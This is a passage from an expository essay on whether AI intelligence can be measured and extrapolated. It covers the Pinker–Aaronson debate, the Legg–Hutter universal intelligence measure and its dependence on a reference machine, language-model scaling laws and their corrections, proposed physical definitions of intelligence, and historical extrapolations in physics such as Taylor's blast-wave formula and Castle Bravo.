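Pinker's most technical objection is that speed hardly helps with exponential problems. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so he said that searching through them a thousand times faster would make no more difference than a rounding error.

Suppose a theory's complexity is its length in bits, and that each extra bit doubles the number of candidate theories. Suppose a searcher who tries every candidate needs a year to get through the 40-bit theories.

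| Length of theory | Search at normal speed | Search at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 50 bits | 1,024 years | 1 year |
| 60 bits | about 1 million years | about 1,000 years |

Ten doublings multiply the work by 2^10, or 1,024, so a searcher that runs a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. If the true theory is 200 bits long, neither searcher will ever find it. John Lawrence Aspden, another reader, objected that the search would still run a thousand times faster. He and Pinker are both right, because the speed-up cuts the time to reach any given theory by a factor of a thousand but hardly changes the length of theory within reach.

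Aaronson replied that Pinker had changed the example. Einstein was extraordinarily good at finding shortcuts to the few theories worth considering, rather than trying every one. A simulation of him would be just as good, because it would do whatever he did. Aaronson added the speed only after assuming this skill.

This reply works completely for the theories that Einstein did find. Using all his shortcuts, he took about ten years to find general relativity, so the simulation takes four days. For theories beyond his reach, the answer depends on how quickly problems got harder for him, which nobody knows. If his shortcuts meant that the work doubled only with every tenth bit, the same speed-up would extend his reach by about 100 bits instead of ten.

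Another difficulty is the need for experiments. Pinker pointed out that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the world, and that scientists need the data to know which theories to look at next. Deutsch agrees. In Walker's dialogue, he says that a machine trying to improve its own hardware would have to do experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. He therefore considers runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of AI doom stories.

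Aaronson had allowed for this from the start. His simulated Einstein can ask human physicists to do experiments, but the wait will seem excruciatingly long to him. At a thousand times normal speed, a month in the laboratory lasts 83 years for him.

The waiting matters more when experiments take up more of a project. If a ten-year project is half thinking, the thinking shrinks from five years to about two days, but the experiments still take five years, so the project goes only twice as fast. If it is 99% thinking, it takes about 40 days, which is 91 times as fast. Relativity may have been mostly thinking. Araújo dates the theories Einstein needed for special relativity to 1862 and estimates that a superintelligence could have discovered special relativity then, 43 years early. Araújo's estimate for general relativity is 53 years early. Developing a new drug would speed up less, because doctors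 have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

Pinker is right that speeding up scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. But human scientists have to wait for the same experiments, so the machines would still be ahead of them. Aaronson came to think that nearly the whole dispute is about how far pure intellectual ability can change the world. He admitted he had no conclusive argument that it could change the world very much.

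### Two meanings of "coherent"

Aaronson and Pinker disagree about whether superintelligence is "coherent" because they mean different things by the word. Aaronson considers the idea coherent if we could recognise an instance of it, while Pinker meant coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable".

Pinker distrusts recognition as a test because it is subjective and hypothetical. He says he could claim that he would recognise a square circle, which would have four equal perpendicular sides and all its points at the same distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could call this a clear concept that nothing can logically satisfy. But he imagined a boss who asks for a square circle by the morning. The employee would have to ask what the boss meant. The boss might accept four arcs that meet at corners, or a diamond, which counts as a circle if one measures distance by adding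 the horizontal and vertical steps. Until the boss explains, his request is incoherent in the ordinary sense.

Peter Gerdes, commenting on the same post, suggested a third meaning. Although it is easy to describe what magic would do (people perform rituals and things happen), nobody can give a remotely plausible account of physical laws that would produce it. He thought Pinker was saying the same about superintelligence.

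Aaronson's example fits all three meanings well. We would recognise a community of sped-up geniuses by its work. If thinking is computation, nothing in physics obviously rules out such a community, although building it may be hopelessly difficult. Its underlying mechanism is whatever happens in human brains, even if that turns out to be a large collection of Pinker's gadgets.

### The limits that evolution put on the brain

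The sped-up Einstein is only a faster human, but Aaronson also thinks that better minds than ours are possible. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a severe shortage of energy all limited the size of the human brain. Evolution also didn't select for skill at algebraic number theory, because that skill didn't help anybody survive. A computer in a warehouse has none of these limits. Aaronson asks why we should think that human brains have come anywhere near what is physically possible.

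This is a good reason to doubt that human ability is the maximum. The width of the pelvis limits the size of a baby's head, and it would be a strange coincidence if that limit also allowed for the best possible mathematician. But the argument doesn't show how far ability could exceed ours, or how hard it would be to achieve.

Aaronson describes a superintelligence as exceeding von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. This brings back the scale that his first example avoided, because an ordering alone can't show that two gaps are equal. He could instead say that the machine would solve many problems von Neumann couldn't, and fail at few that von Neumann could solve.

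Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a similar argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* they answer "No". They agree with critics such as Davis that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they see no reason why these complications should stop AI close to the human level. They say that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans have plainly far surpassed chimpanzees.

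The gap between chimpanzees and humans is obvious without a scale, and it shows that two fairly similar kinds of brain can differ greatly in ability. But one past case is weak evidence that a similar gap is possible above humans. Part of the human lead also comes from knowledge that people have passed on for thousands of years, and a person who grew up alone without it couldn't get to the Moon.

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human history that not every task needs its own gadget. Bees have brains specialised for hives and can't build dams. But roughly the same genes that let people chip handaxes produced the brains that designed nuclear reactors, so humans didn't need a special "nuclear reactor" area in the brain. They argue that these tasks must share some pattern that human brains can use. Pinker could answer that the pattern comes from a few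 dozen gadgets working together. If so, a limited set of gadgets can handle tasks that evolution never prepared it for, and his claim that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments matters much less.

### Legg and Hutter's formal measure

In 2006, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a normative model of general intelligence, meaning an account of what an ideally intelligent system would do. Pinker complained 16 years later that no logician had ever outlined one. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the 2006 paper, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to Pinker's own definition. Legg and Hutter gave a longer account in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

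They describe every task as a repeated exchange in which the agent takes an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

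The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
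- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values. Legg and Hutter want simple environments to count most because they see preferring the simplest explanation as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an IQ test.

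The measure puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it does very well in one fairly complicated environment and badly in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward beats both. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It starts with the measure's own weights for the environments, revises them as it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Universal Intelligence* doesn't say where humans rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

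Pinker's claim that nobody had outlined a normative model is therefore wrong. But nobody can compute the measure exactly, because finding K for an environment requires knowing that no shorter program produces it, and no general method can tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that also counts running time, or testing agents on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward.

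The reference machine is a more serious problem for a scale of intelligence. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. In a simple example, there are only three environments and two agents, a chess specialist and a generalist.

| Environment | Bits on machine A | Bits on machine B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
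| Coin game | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

Programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits get weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. On machine A, the generalist scores about 0.21 and the specialist 0.001. The agents are the same on machine B, but chess happens to have a short program there, so the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist 0.09.

Such differences are limited. One machine can run the other's programs if it first loads a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. This limit is enough for predicting a sequence, since the change adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but it isn't enough for an agent that has to act.

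Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary computable way of behaving. For any such behavior, they construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment where life goes on as usual while the agent behaves that way, but where the agent never gets another reward after any departure from it. AIXI, if it uses this machine, starts out expecting that punishment. As long as it obeys, everything it sees fits the expectation, so unless obeying promises almost no reward, it never disobeys and never learns whether the punishment is real.

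An AIXI built on such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary machine, while an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", and Hutter is one of its inventors. Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no theorem can make AIXI independent of the machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

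The machines in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they may be right. But nobody has found a way to say which machines are natural. One could accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski object to the weights themselves. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they add that people disagree enormously about what is simple. Yudkowsky and Soares say that computer science has already solved the question of what "simple" means, but the solution they name, the Solomonoff prior, also depends on a reference machine. Legg and Hutter have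 a partial defence. There are infinitely many environments, so nobody can weight them all equally, and any weights that add up to a finite total must be tiny for all but a few. Some environments therefore have to count most, although mathematics doesn't determine which ones.

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the measure would be awkward to extrapolate. Its scores can't go above 1, so an agent that scores 0.6 can never double its score, however many new problems it learns to solve. An exponential rise on this scale would have to stop, and we couldn't tell from that whether the agents had reached the limit of what they could do in science or engineering.

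## The case from scaling laws and the physics of learning systems

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure, and Aaronson can describe his community of sped-up geniuses without one. Other defenders of extrapolation start with loss, which researchers can calculate for any language model. Several of these defenders trained as physicists, and they compare their results with the laws of gases.

### How loss falls

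A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model assigned probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Researchers average these losses over a long text and express the result in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

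Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. The loss followed similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. The law for size held over a millionfold range and the law for computing power over a hundred-millionfold range, but the exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the computing power lowers it by about 3%.

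Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work, had trained as theoretical physicists. They varied the size of their networks enormously and looked for details they could ignore, much as physicists do when they study matter in bulk. The shape of a network made little difference, and one with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and McCandlish suggest that their relations resemble the ideal gas law, which connects a gas's pressure, volume and temperature almost regardless of what its molecules are like. They describe their findings as a "thermodynamics" and would like to find the "statistical mechanics" underneath it, a theory that would derive the behaviour of the whole from its parts.

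Without that theory, Kaplan and colleagues wrote, it was difficult to determine when the laws could be trusted. Their curves showed no sign of flattening, but they knew the curves must eventually flatten, because even a perfect predictor can't be sure of the next word. Their laws also contradicted each other when extended. Their recipe for using computing power efficiently increased the data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what the law for data allows. The two curves cross at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, with a loss of about 1.7 nats. At least one law has to fail by then, just as the straight lines through Olympic sprint times have to fail before the times reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing marks the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

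Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula from the start. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size and the last is the penalty for its limited training.

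For 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.937. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so increasing both tenfold requires a hundred times as much.

| Size and data | Computing power | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
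| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 1.937 | 0.247 | 14.4% |
| Ten times both | 100 | 1.814 | 0.124 | 16.3% |
| A hundred times both | 10,000 | 1.752 | 0.062 | 17.3% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 0 | 18.5% |

A hundredfold rise in computing power lowers the loss by only 6%, but it halves the distance to the floor, as does the next hundredfold rise. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the larger model gives the actual text a probability about 10^53 times higher than the smaller one. All three figures describe the same improvement. Loss has a unit and a true zero, so percentages of it are meaningful, but they don't show whether the improvement is large. Kaplan and colleagues thought that distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might significantly improve quality.

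### Testing the formula outside its range

Even the first row of the table is an extrapolation, because its model has over four times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit. That model is a real one, Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. If so, Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, was about four times too large for the computing power used to train it. Chinchilla used the same computing power with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

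That prediction from small models to a large one succeeded, and it overturned an earlier prediction of the same kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the earlier mistake to the method of Kaplan and colleagues, who extrapolated the best division of resources from the early part of many training runs instead of from finished runs. This made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. Their curves fitted the data very well, but the advice drawn from them was still wrong.

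The constants in the newer formula also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and fitted the same formula again. They obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponent for data to 0.28 made the fit worse. Stopping early also made the range they reported for one quantity, 0.454 to 0.455, implausibly narrow. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

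The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974 and a model with ten times the parameters and data a loss of 1.886, a fall of 4.4% instead of 6.3%. The original formula gives the larger model a loss of 1.814, which is slightly below the new floor, so according to the corrected fit no model of any size could reach it. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the floor, which has a standard error of 0.03, but that uncertainty is a problem for long extrapolations. The original constants put Chinchilla 0.247 nats above the floor and the corrected ones only 0.157, so the corrected fit leaves over a third less room for improvement.

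The correction supports Hoffmann and colleagues' main advice. Their published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but they used 20 for Chinchilla, and their other two methods also gave about 20, as do the corrected constants. The 2026 survey reports that the result has also held up under sizable perturbations. However, Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the relation between computing power and the lowest loss achievable with it, so lines fitted to their smaller models and to their larger ones gave different forecasts. They did not include this curve in their formula.

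### Where the exponents might come from

One premise of the critics' argument from physics, as reconstructed earlier, is that nobody can explain what makes an intelligence score rise. A theory of the scaling exponents would provide such an explanation, at least for loss, and could show when to expect the trend to stop.

Anyone proposing such a theory first has to decide which exponent to explain. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size is 0.076, while Hoffmann and colleagues' is 0.34. Much of the gap comes from the formulas, because Kaplan's has loss falling toward zero and Hoffmann's has it falling toward a floor above zero. With unlimited data, the Hoffmann curve falls as if its exponent were 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at one billion, on either side of Kaplan's figure. The two groups may therefore have measured nearly the same curve over this range, but their formulas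 predict different losses beyond it.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared their exponents with existing theory. Results for simple two-layer networks suggest an exponent of 1/2 for size, and results for step-by-step training suggest at most 1/2 for data. Ten times the data would divide the data term by 3.2 if the exponent were 1/2, but by only 1.9 at the measured 0.28. The theories predict a power law, but real language models improve more slowly than an exponent of 1/2 would imply.

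One explanation for the slower improvement is the number of independent ways in which the data vary, called their dimension. Suppose a network divides the space of possible inputs into N regions and learns one answer for each. If the inputs vary along a single line, multiplying the number of regions by ten makes each a tenth as wide. If they vary in ten independent ways, it makes each region only about 21% narrower in each direction, because 10^(1/10) is about 1.26. In general, the width shrinks as N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension. If the error is proportional to the width, the exponent is 1/d. If the network fits a slope within each region and the loss depends on the square of the error, the exponent is 4/d.

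Kaplan and colleagues mention a rough version of this idea, that the exponent may be the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. The idea explains why the relation is a power law and why the exponent is small, but it doesn't give the exponent's value unless someone measures d separately. Working backwards from the published exponents for size gives a d from 3 to 53, depending on the exponent and the version of the theory used.

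The idea makes one prediction that doesn't require knowing d. The distance between training examples scattered through the same space also shrinks as D^(−1/d), so if the network fills the gaps between them in the same way, the exponents for size and data should be equal. The original estimates of 0.34 and 0.28 fit this poorly, but Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates of 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02, fit it well.

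A theory by Eric Michaud and others starts instead from the skills a model learns. It assumes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or continuing a rhyme, and that a model learns the most common ones first. It also assumes that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). With a = 0.34, the tenth skill is needed about 22 times less often than the first. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others, and these errors add up to a remaining loss proportional to n^−a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the exponent for size is a. Besiroglu and colleagues list this theory among those that used the Hoffmann estimates.

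Learning a rare skill also requires enough text for it to appear several times. The number of skills that a model can learn from D tokens then grows as D^(1/(1+a)), which makes the exponent for data a/(1+a), where a is the exponent for size. With the original estimate of 0.34 for size, the theory predicts 0.25 for data, fairly close to the published 0.28. With the corrected estimate of 0.348, it predicts 0.26, which is much further from the corrected measurement of 0.366. A more complicated version might avoid this mismatch, perhaps by letting rare skills take up more parameters.

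The skills theory matters to the dispute even if its exponent is wrong. It describes a model's knowledge as many separate gadgets, as Pinker describes a mind, yet it still produces a smooth curve with a definite value at every point. Loss, like a computer's speed, depends on the mix of work, and here how often text requires each skill determines that mix.

### Gases and epicycles

Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a statistical mechanics of learning, and Dan Roberts, a physicist who became an AI researcher, argues in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that large networks are suited to one. He begins with a room containing about 10^25 molecules of gas. Following every molecule and adding up its collisions with the walls would, in principle, show how pressure arises, but it wouldn't explain why pressure rises with temperature. Physicists explain this by working out how the molecules'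 velocities are distributed and deriving the ideal gas law from that distribution.

The method works because averages over many parts vary little. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points, and in a million tosses by about 0.05. Physicists then correct the simple law step by step for systems that are smaller or less ideal. Roberts says that deep networks, which consist of very many simple artificial neurons, suit the same treatment. Programmers can already trace how a network computes an output from its input, and the physicist's methods are supposed to explain why it produces that output and how its behaviour changes with size.

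This is a good reason to expect simple laws for large networks. The comparison with a gas is weaker for a trained network, because oxygen molecules are interchangeable but training gives the parts of a network different functions. A psychologist would want to know about those functions. A theory could predict a network's average error very accurately without predicting whether the network can do geometry.

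Roberts thinks physics rules out unlimited growth. When he wrote, a supercomputer for training a leading model cost about $100 million, and he thought some very large companies might be able to spend $10 billion. At constant prices, that would buy a hundred times as much computing power, enough to halve the distance to Hoffmann and colleagues' floor once. The physical limit is far beyond any budget, since about 10^37 graphics processors in one place would collapse into a black hole. Roberts expects further progress to need "new ideas that go beyond pure compute scaling".

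Another physicist, Douglas Natelson, thinks the present approach to AI may be wrong. In *Artificial intelligence, extrapolation, and physical constraints* (2024), he compares it to Ptolemaic astronomy, which could reproduce the paths of the planets very precisely by adding enough epicycles, or circles upon circles. Newton's mechanics describes the same paths far more compactly, with a few principles that cover every case. Natelson suspects that a similar improvement is possible in AI, because current systems draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, while a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts, a millionth of 20 megawatts.

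One of his readers joked that epicycles are a Fourier expansion, a sum of circular motions that can reproduce any repeating path if it has enough terms. Epicycles therefore follow a scaling law too, which makes the comparison more awkward for anyone who relies on such laws. If a path has a sharp corner, doubling the number of circles cuts the average squared error to about an eighth. An astronomer could measure the error for ten, twenty and forty circles, extrapolate correctly to a thousand, and be no closer to a theory of gravity. Each set of circles describes only the path it was fitted to, whereas Newton's law also applies to comets and to planets that nobody has observed yet.

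Language models are somewhat less confined. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher than on the kind of text the models had trained on, but by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together. This is evidence that larger models learn something that carries over to new material, although all of that material was human writing. Another reader of Natelson's post objected more simply that even inefficient methods may be sufficient. This seems right. The brain's low power consumption shows that a more efficient design is possible, but not that the present design can't reach the same ability using more power.

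### From prediction error to ability

The scaling laws are a much better basis for extrapolation than a feeling that machines keep getting cleverer. They relate measured quantities, they have held over very wide ranges, and at least one prediction beyond the range of the fit succeeded. But they describe error in predicting text, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which can look smooth without indicating which technologies are behind it.

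The skills theory shows why a model's ability can change substantially when its loss barely does. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.000002 nats, which is too small to see on a chart. Yet a model might need that skill to find the mistake in a proof. Loss weights each skill by how often it is needed to predict text, while people who ask how intelligent a system is usually weight skills differently. Finding out whether ability rises as loss falls therefore requires evidence about tasks.

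Two papers from 2026 try to avoid this step by defining intelligence itself as a physical quantity. In Fagan (2026), *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, it is the ratio

χ = W / I,

where W is the goal-directed work that a system brings about in its surroundings and I is the information that it processes irreversibly. Processing is irreversible when it merges states that were previously distinct, as resetting a memory cell does, so that nobody can tell afterwards what the cell contained. Physics sets a minimum price for this, about 3 × 10^−21 joules for each bit at room temperature. To find W, one compares what happens when the system acts with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. A system therefore gets no credit for standing beside a waterfall.

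The ratio is measured in joules per nat, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. But a controller that opens the gate of a reservoir might erase one bit, or 0.69 nats, while the water releases a billion joules towards a specified goal. The controller would then score about 1.4 billion joules per nat. A mathematician who spends a year on a proof erases a vast amount of information and does little physical work. The proof may eventually help somebody build a power station, and then the mathematician's score depends on when one stops counting. Fagan accepts part of this. He says that small, targeted actions can have large effects, as when a single flipped bit sets off a large automated response, and that his ratio measures physical efficiency and doesn't directly measure success at a task. The ratio may be useful to engineers, but few people would say it ranks systems by intelligence, because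 it puts the reservoir controller far above the mathematician.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures a kind of information capacity instead. A system's "intelligence density" is

log N / C,

where N is now the number of independent outputs that the system can produce, and C is the length in bits of its full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one gives no help in predicting another. A rock scores about zero because it does almost nothing that depends on its input. A table that lists the products of all pairs of single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01. Larger tables score even less, since every new answer takes up more space.

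A program for long multiplication needs only about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. For two n-digit numbers, its density is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.83 for 100-digit numbers and grows with n. Choi says that a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same length. This criterion captures an important part of intelligence, the difference between memorising answers and having a method, and resembles Chollet's idea that an intelligent system generalises beyond the cases it has met.

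Density gives strange results, though, when treated as an amount of intelligence. Choi estimates that describing a human brain takes about 10^14 bits. A person with enough paper can multiply the same 100-digit numbers as the program, so the program is over a hundred billion times as dense as the person at multiplication. The test for knowing doesn't correct this ranking, because an addition program, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all pass it. Choi explains that dedicated machines have high density and general ones have low density, and calls the brain's low score on any single subject "the cost of breadth". But breadth is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and extrapolating density upward would predict more compact special-purpose programs.

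## Why extrapolation works in physics, and where it has failed there

Both sides of the dispute treat physics as the model of sound extrapolation. Defenders compare neural networks with gases, and critics can reply that intelligence is nothing like mass. But physicists have also applied laws beyond the range where they hold, sometimes when the quantities were well defined and the law had passed every earlier test.

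### The energy of the first atomic bomb

In 1941 the physicist Geoffrey Taylor learned that a nuclear fission bomb might be possible. In *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion*, he worked out how its blast would spread, more than four years before anyone exploded one. He assumed that an amount of energy E was released at a single point in air of density ρ, and calculated the radius R of the blast wave after a time t.

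Units nearly determine the answer. Energy has the units kg·m²/s² and density has the units kg/m³. Dividing energy by density cancels the kilograms and leaves m⁵/s², and multiplying by t² leaves m⁵. If R depends only on E, ρ and t, then R⁵ must be proportional to Et²/ρ, because any other formula would give a different blast when someone switched from metres to feet. So

E = K × ρR⁵ / t²,

where K is a number without units.

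American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test. Textbook versions of the calculation set K at 1 and use a radius of about 140 metres at 0.025 seconds. With air at 1.25 kg/m³, this gives

E ≈ 1.25 × 140⁵ / 0.025² ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ joules,

or about 26 kilotons of TNT. The official figure for many years was 21 kilotons. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, raised it to 24.8, give or take 2, after dissolving and analysing 13 pieces of the glass that the explosion left behind.

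The textbook answer is partly luck. Taylor lists a radius of 130 metres at 0.025 seconds, which would give only 18 kilotons. E depends on the fifth power of the radius, so an 8% difference in R changes E by 45%. K can't be found from units either, because it depends on how very hot air stores energy. Taylor had to calculate it from the equations of gas flow, and the values he tried gave yields from 9,500 to 34,000 tons. He preferred 16,800 tons because he thought two effects of the heat roughly cancelled each other. Even estimates from the glass vary. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) obtained 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons from four samples and matched this to fission in the plutonium core alone.

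*Explosion analysis from images* (Díaz, 2020) points out that a single photograph can't show that the formula is right, because the calculation assumes the formula. Taylor used 25 photographs. Between 0.24 and 62 milliseconds the time rises 258-fold, so the formula predicts that the radius will grow by a factor of 258^(2/5), or 9.2, from 19.9 metres to 184. The last photograph shows 185. Taylor had made the prediction before there was any explosion to fit it to, so this was a real test.

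The formula fails outside that range, for known physical reasons. At 0.1 milliseconds it gives a radius of nearly 15 metres, but the measured radius was 11. A sphere that size holds only about 7 tonnes of air, not much more than the bomb weighed, so the bomb could not yet be treated as a point. At larger distances, the problem is the pressure of the surrounding air. Taylor's formula for the blast pressure gives 4,100 atmospheres at 30 metres and about 18 at 185 metres, but only 0.11 at a kilometre. That is impossible, because the undisturbed air is already at one atmosphere. Taylor ignored this surrounding pressure, which is valid only while the blast pressure is far higher.

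Díaz applied the formula to the explosion in the port of Beirut in August 2020. It might not have held there, because a chemical explosion releases its energy more slowly than a nuclear one, and this one released it from a whole warehouse. Whether the formula holds depends on the size of the blast relative to its energy, and the early fireball was within the valid range. For 200 milliseconds, the fireball's radius in four videos grew as the formula predicts, which gave a yield of 0.6 kilotons, give or take 0.3.

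This method would not work for an attribute without units. If people could only rank explosions from weak to strong, there would be no kilograms to cancel, and any exponent would be as good as any other. The fitted law for a language model's loss falls between these cases. Loss, parameters and training tokens are all measurable, but they aren't built from shared units as energy is built from kilograms, metres and seconds, so researchers have to find the exponents by experiment. Taylor also had to know which quantities mattered before units could help him.

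### Three extrapolations that failed

In the 1840s, astronomers saw Uranus straying from the path Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the law still held and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on his first night of searching.

Mercury had a similar problem. The long axis of its orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the pull of the known planets accounts for only 532. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, close to the Sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan, and several reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds. Le Verrier had reasoned in the same way, with the same law, for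 both Uranus and Mercury. He could not have learned from Uranus that the law would fail for Mercury, because the relativistic correction for Uranus is about 0.002 arcseconds a century, far too small for anyone to have noticed.

The Rayleigh–Jeans law predicts how strong the light inside a hot oven is at each wavelength. It follows 19th-century physics in giving every possible vibration of the light the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There are more possible vibrations at short wavelengths, so the law implies that the light gets stronger without limit as the wavelength shrinks. In 1900, Max Planck found a formula that fits the measurements at all wavelengths. It assumes that matter takes up and gives off energy in packets, which are larger at shorter wavelengths. When one packet is much larger than kT, most vibrations at that wavelength have no energy.

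| Wavelength | Size of a packet, divided by kT | Old law's answer, divided by the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 0.0025 | 1.001 |
| 10 micrometres | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 1 micrometre | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 25 | 2.4 billion |

The third failure was in predicting the yield of a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), the bomb's designers predicted five to six megatons, but the yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died of radiation sickness.

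Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation false. It holds that the designers overlooked how much lithium-7, which their solid fuel contained along with lithium-6, would add to the explosion. Bates and Chadwick's laboratory, Los Alamos, recalculated the explosion with modern programs and found that reactions in lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they say the true cause may never be fully understood.

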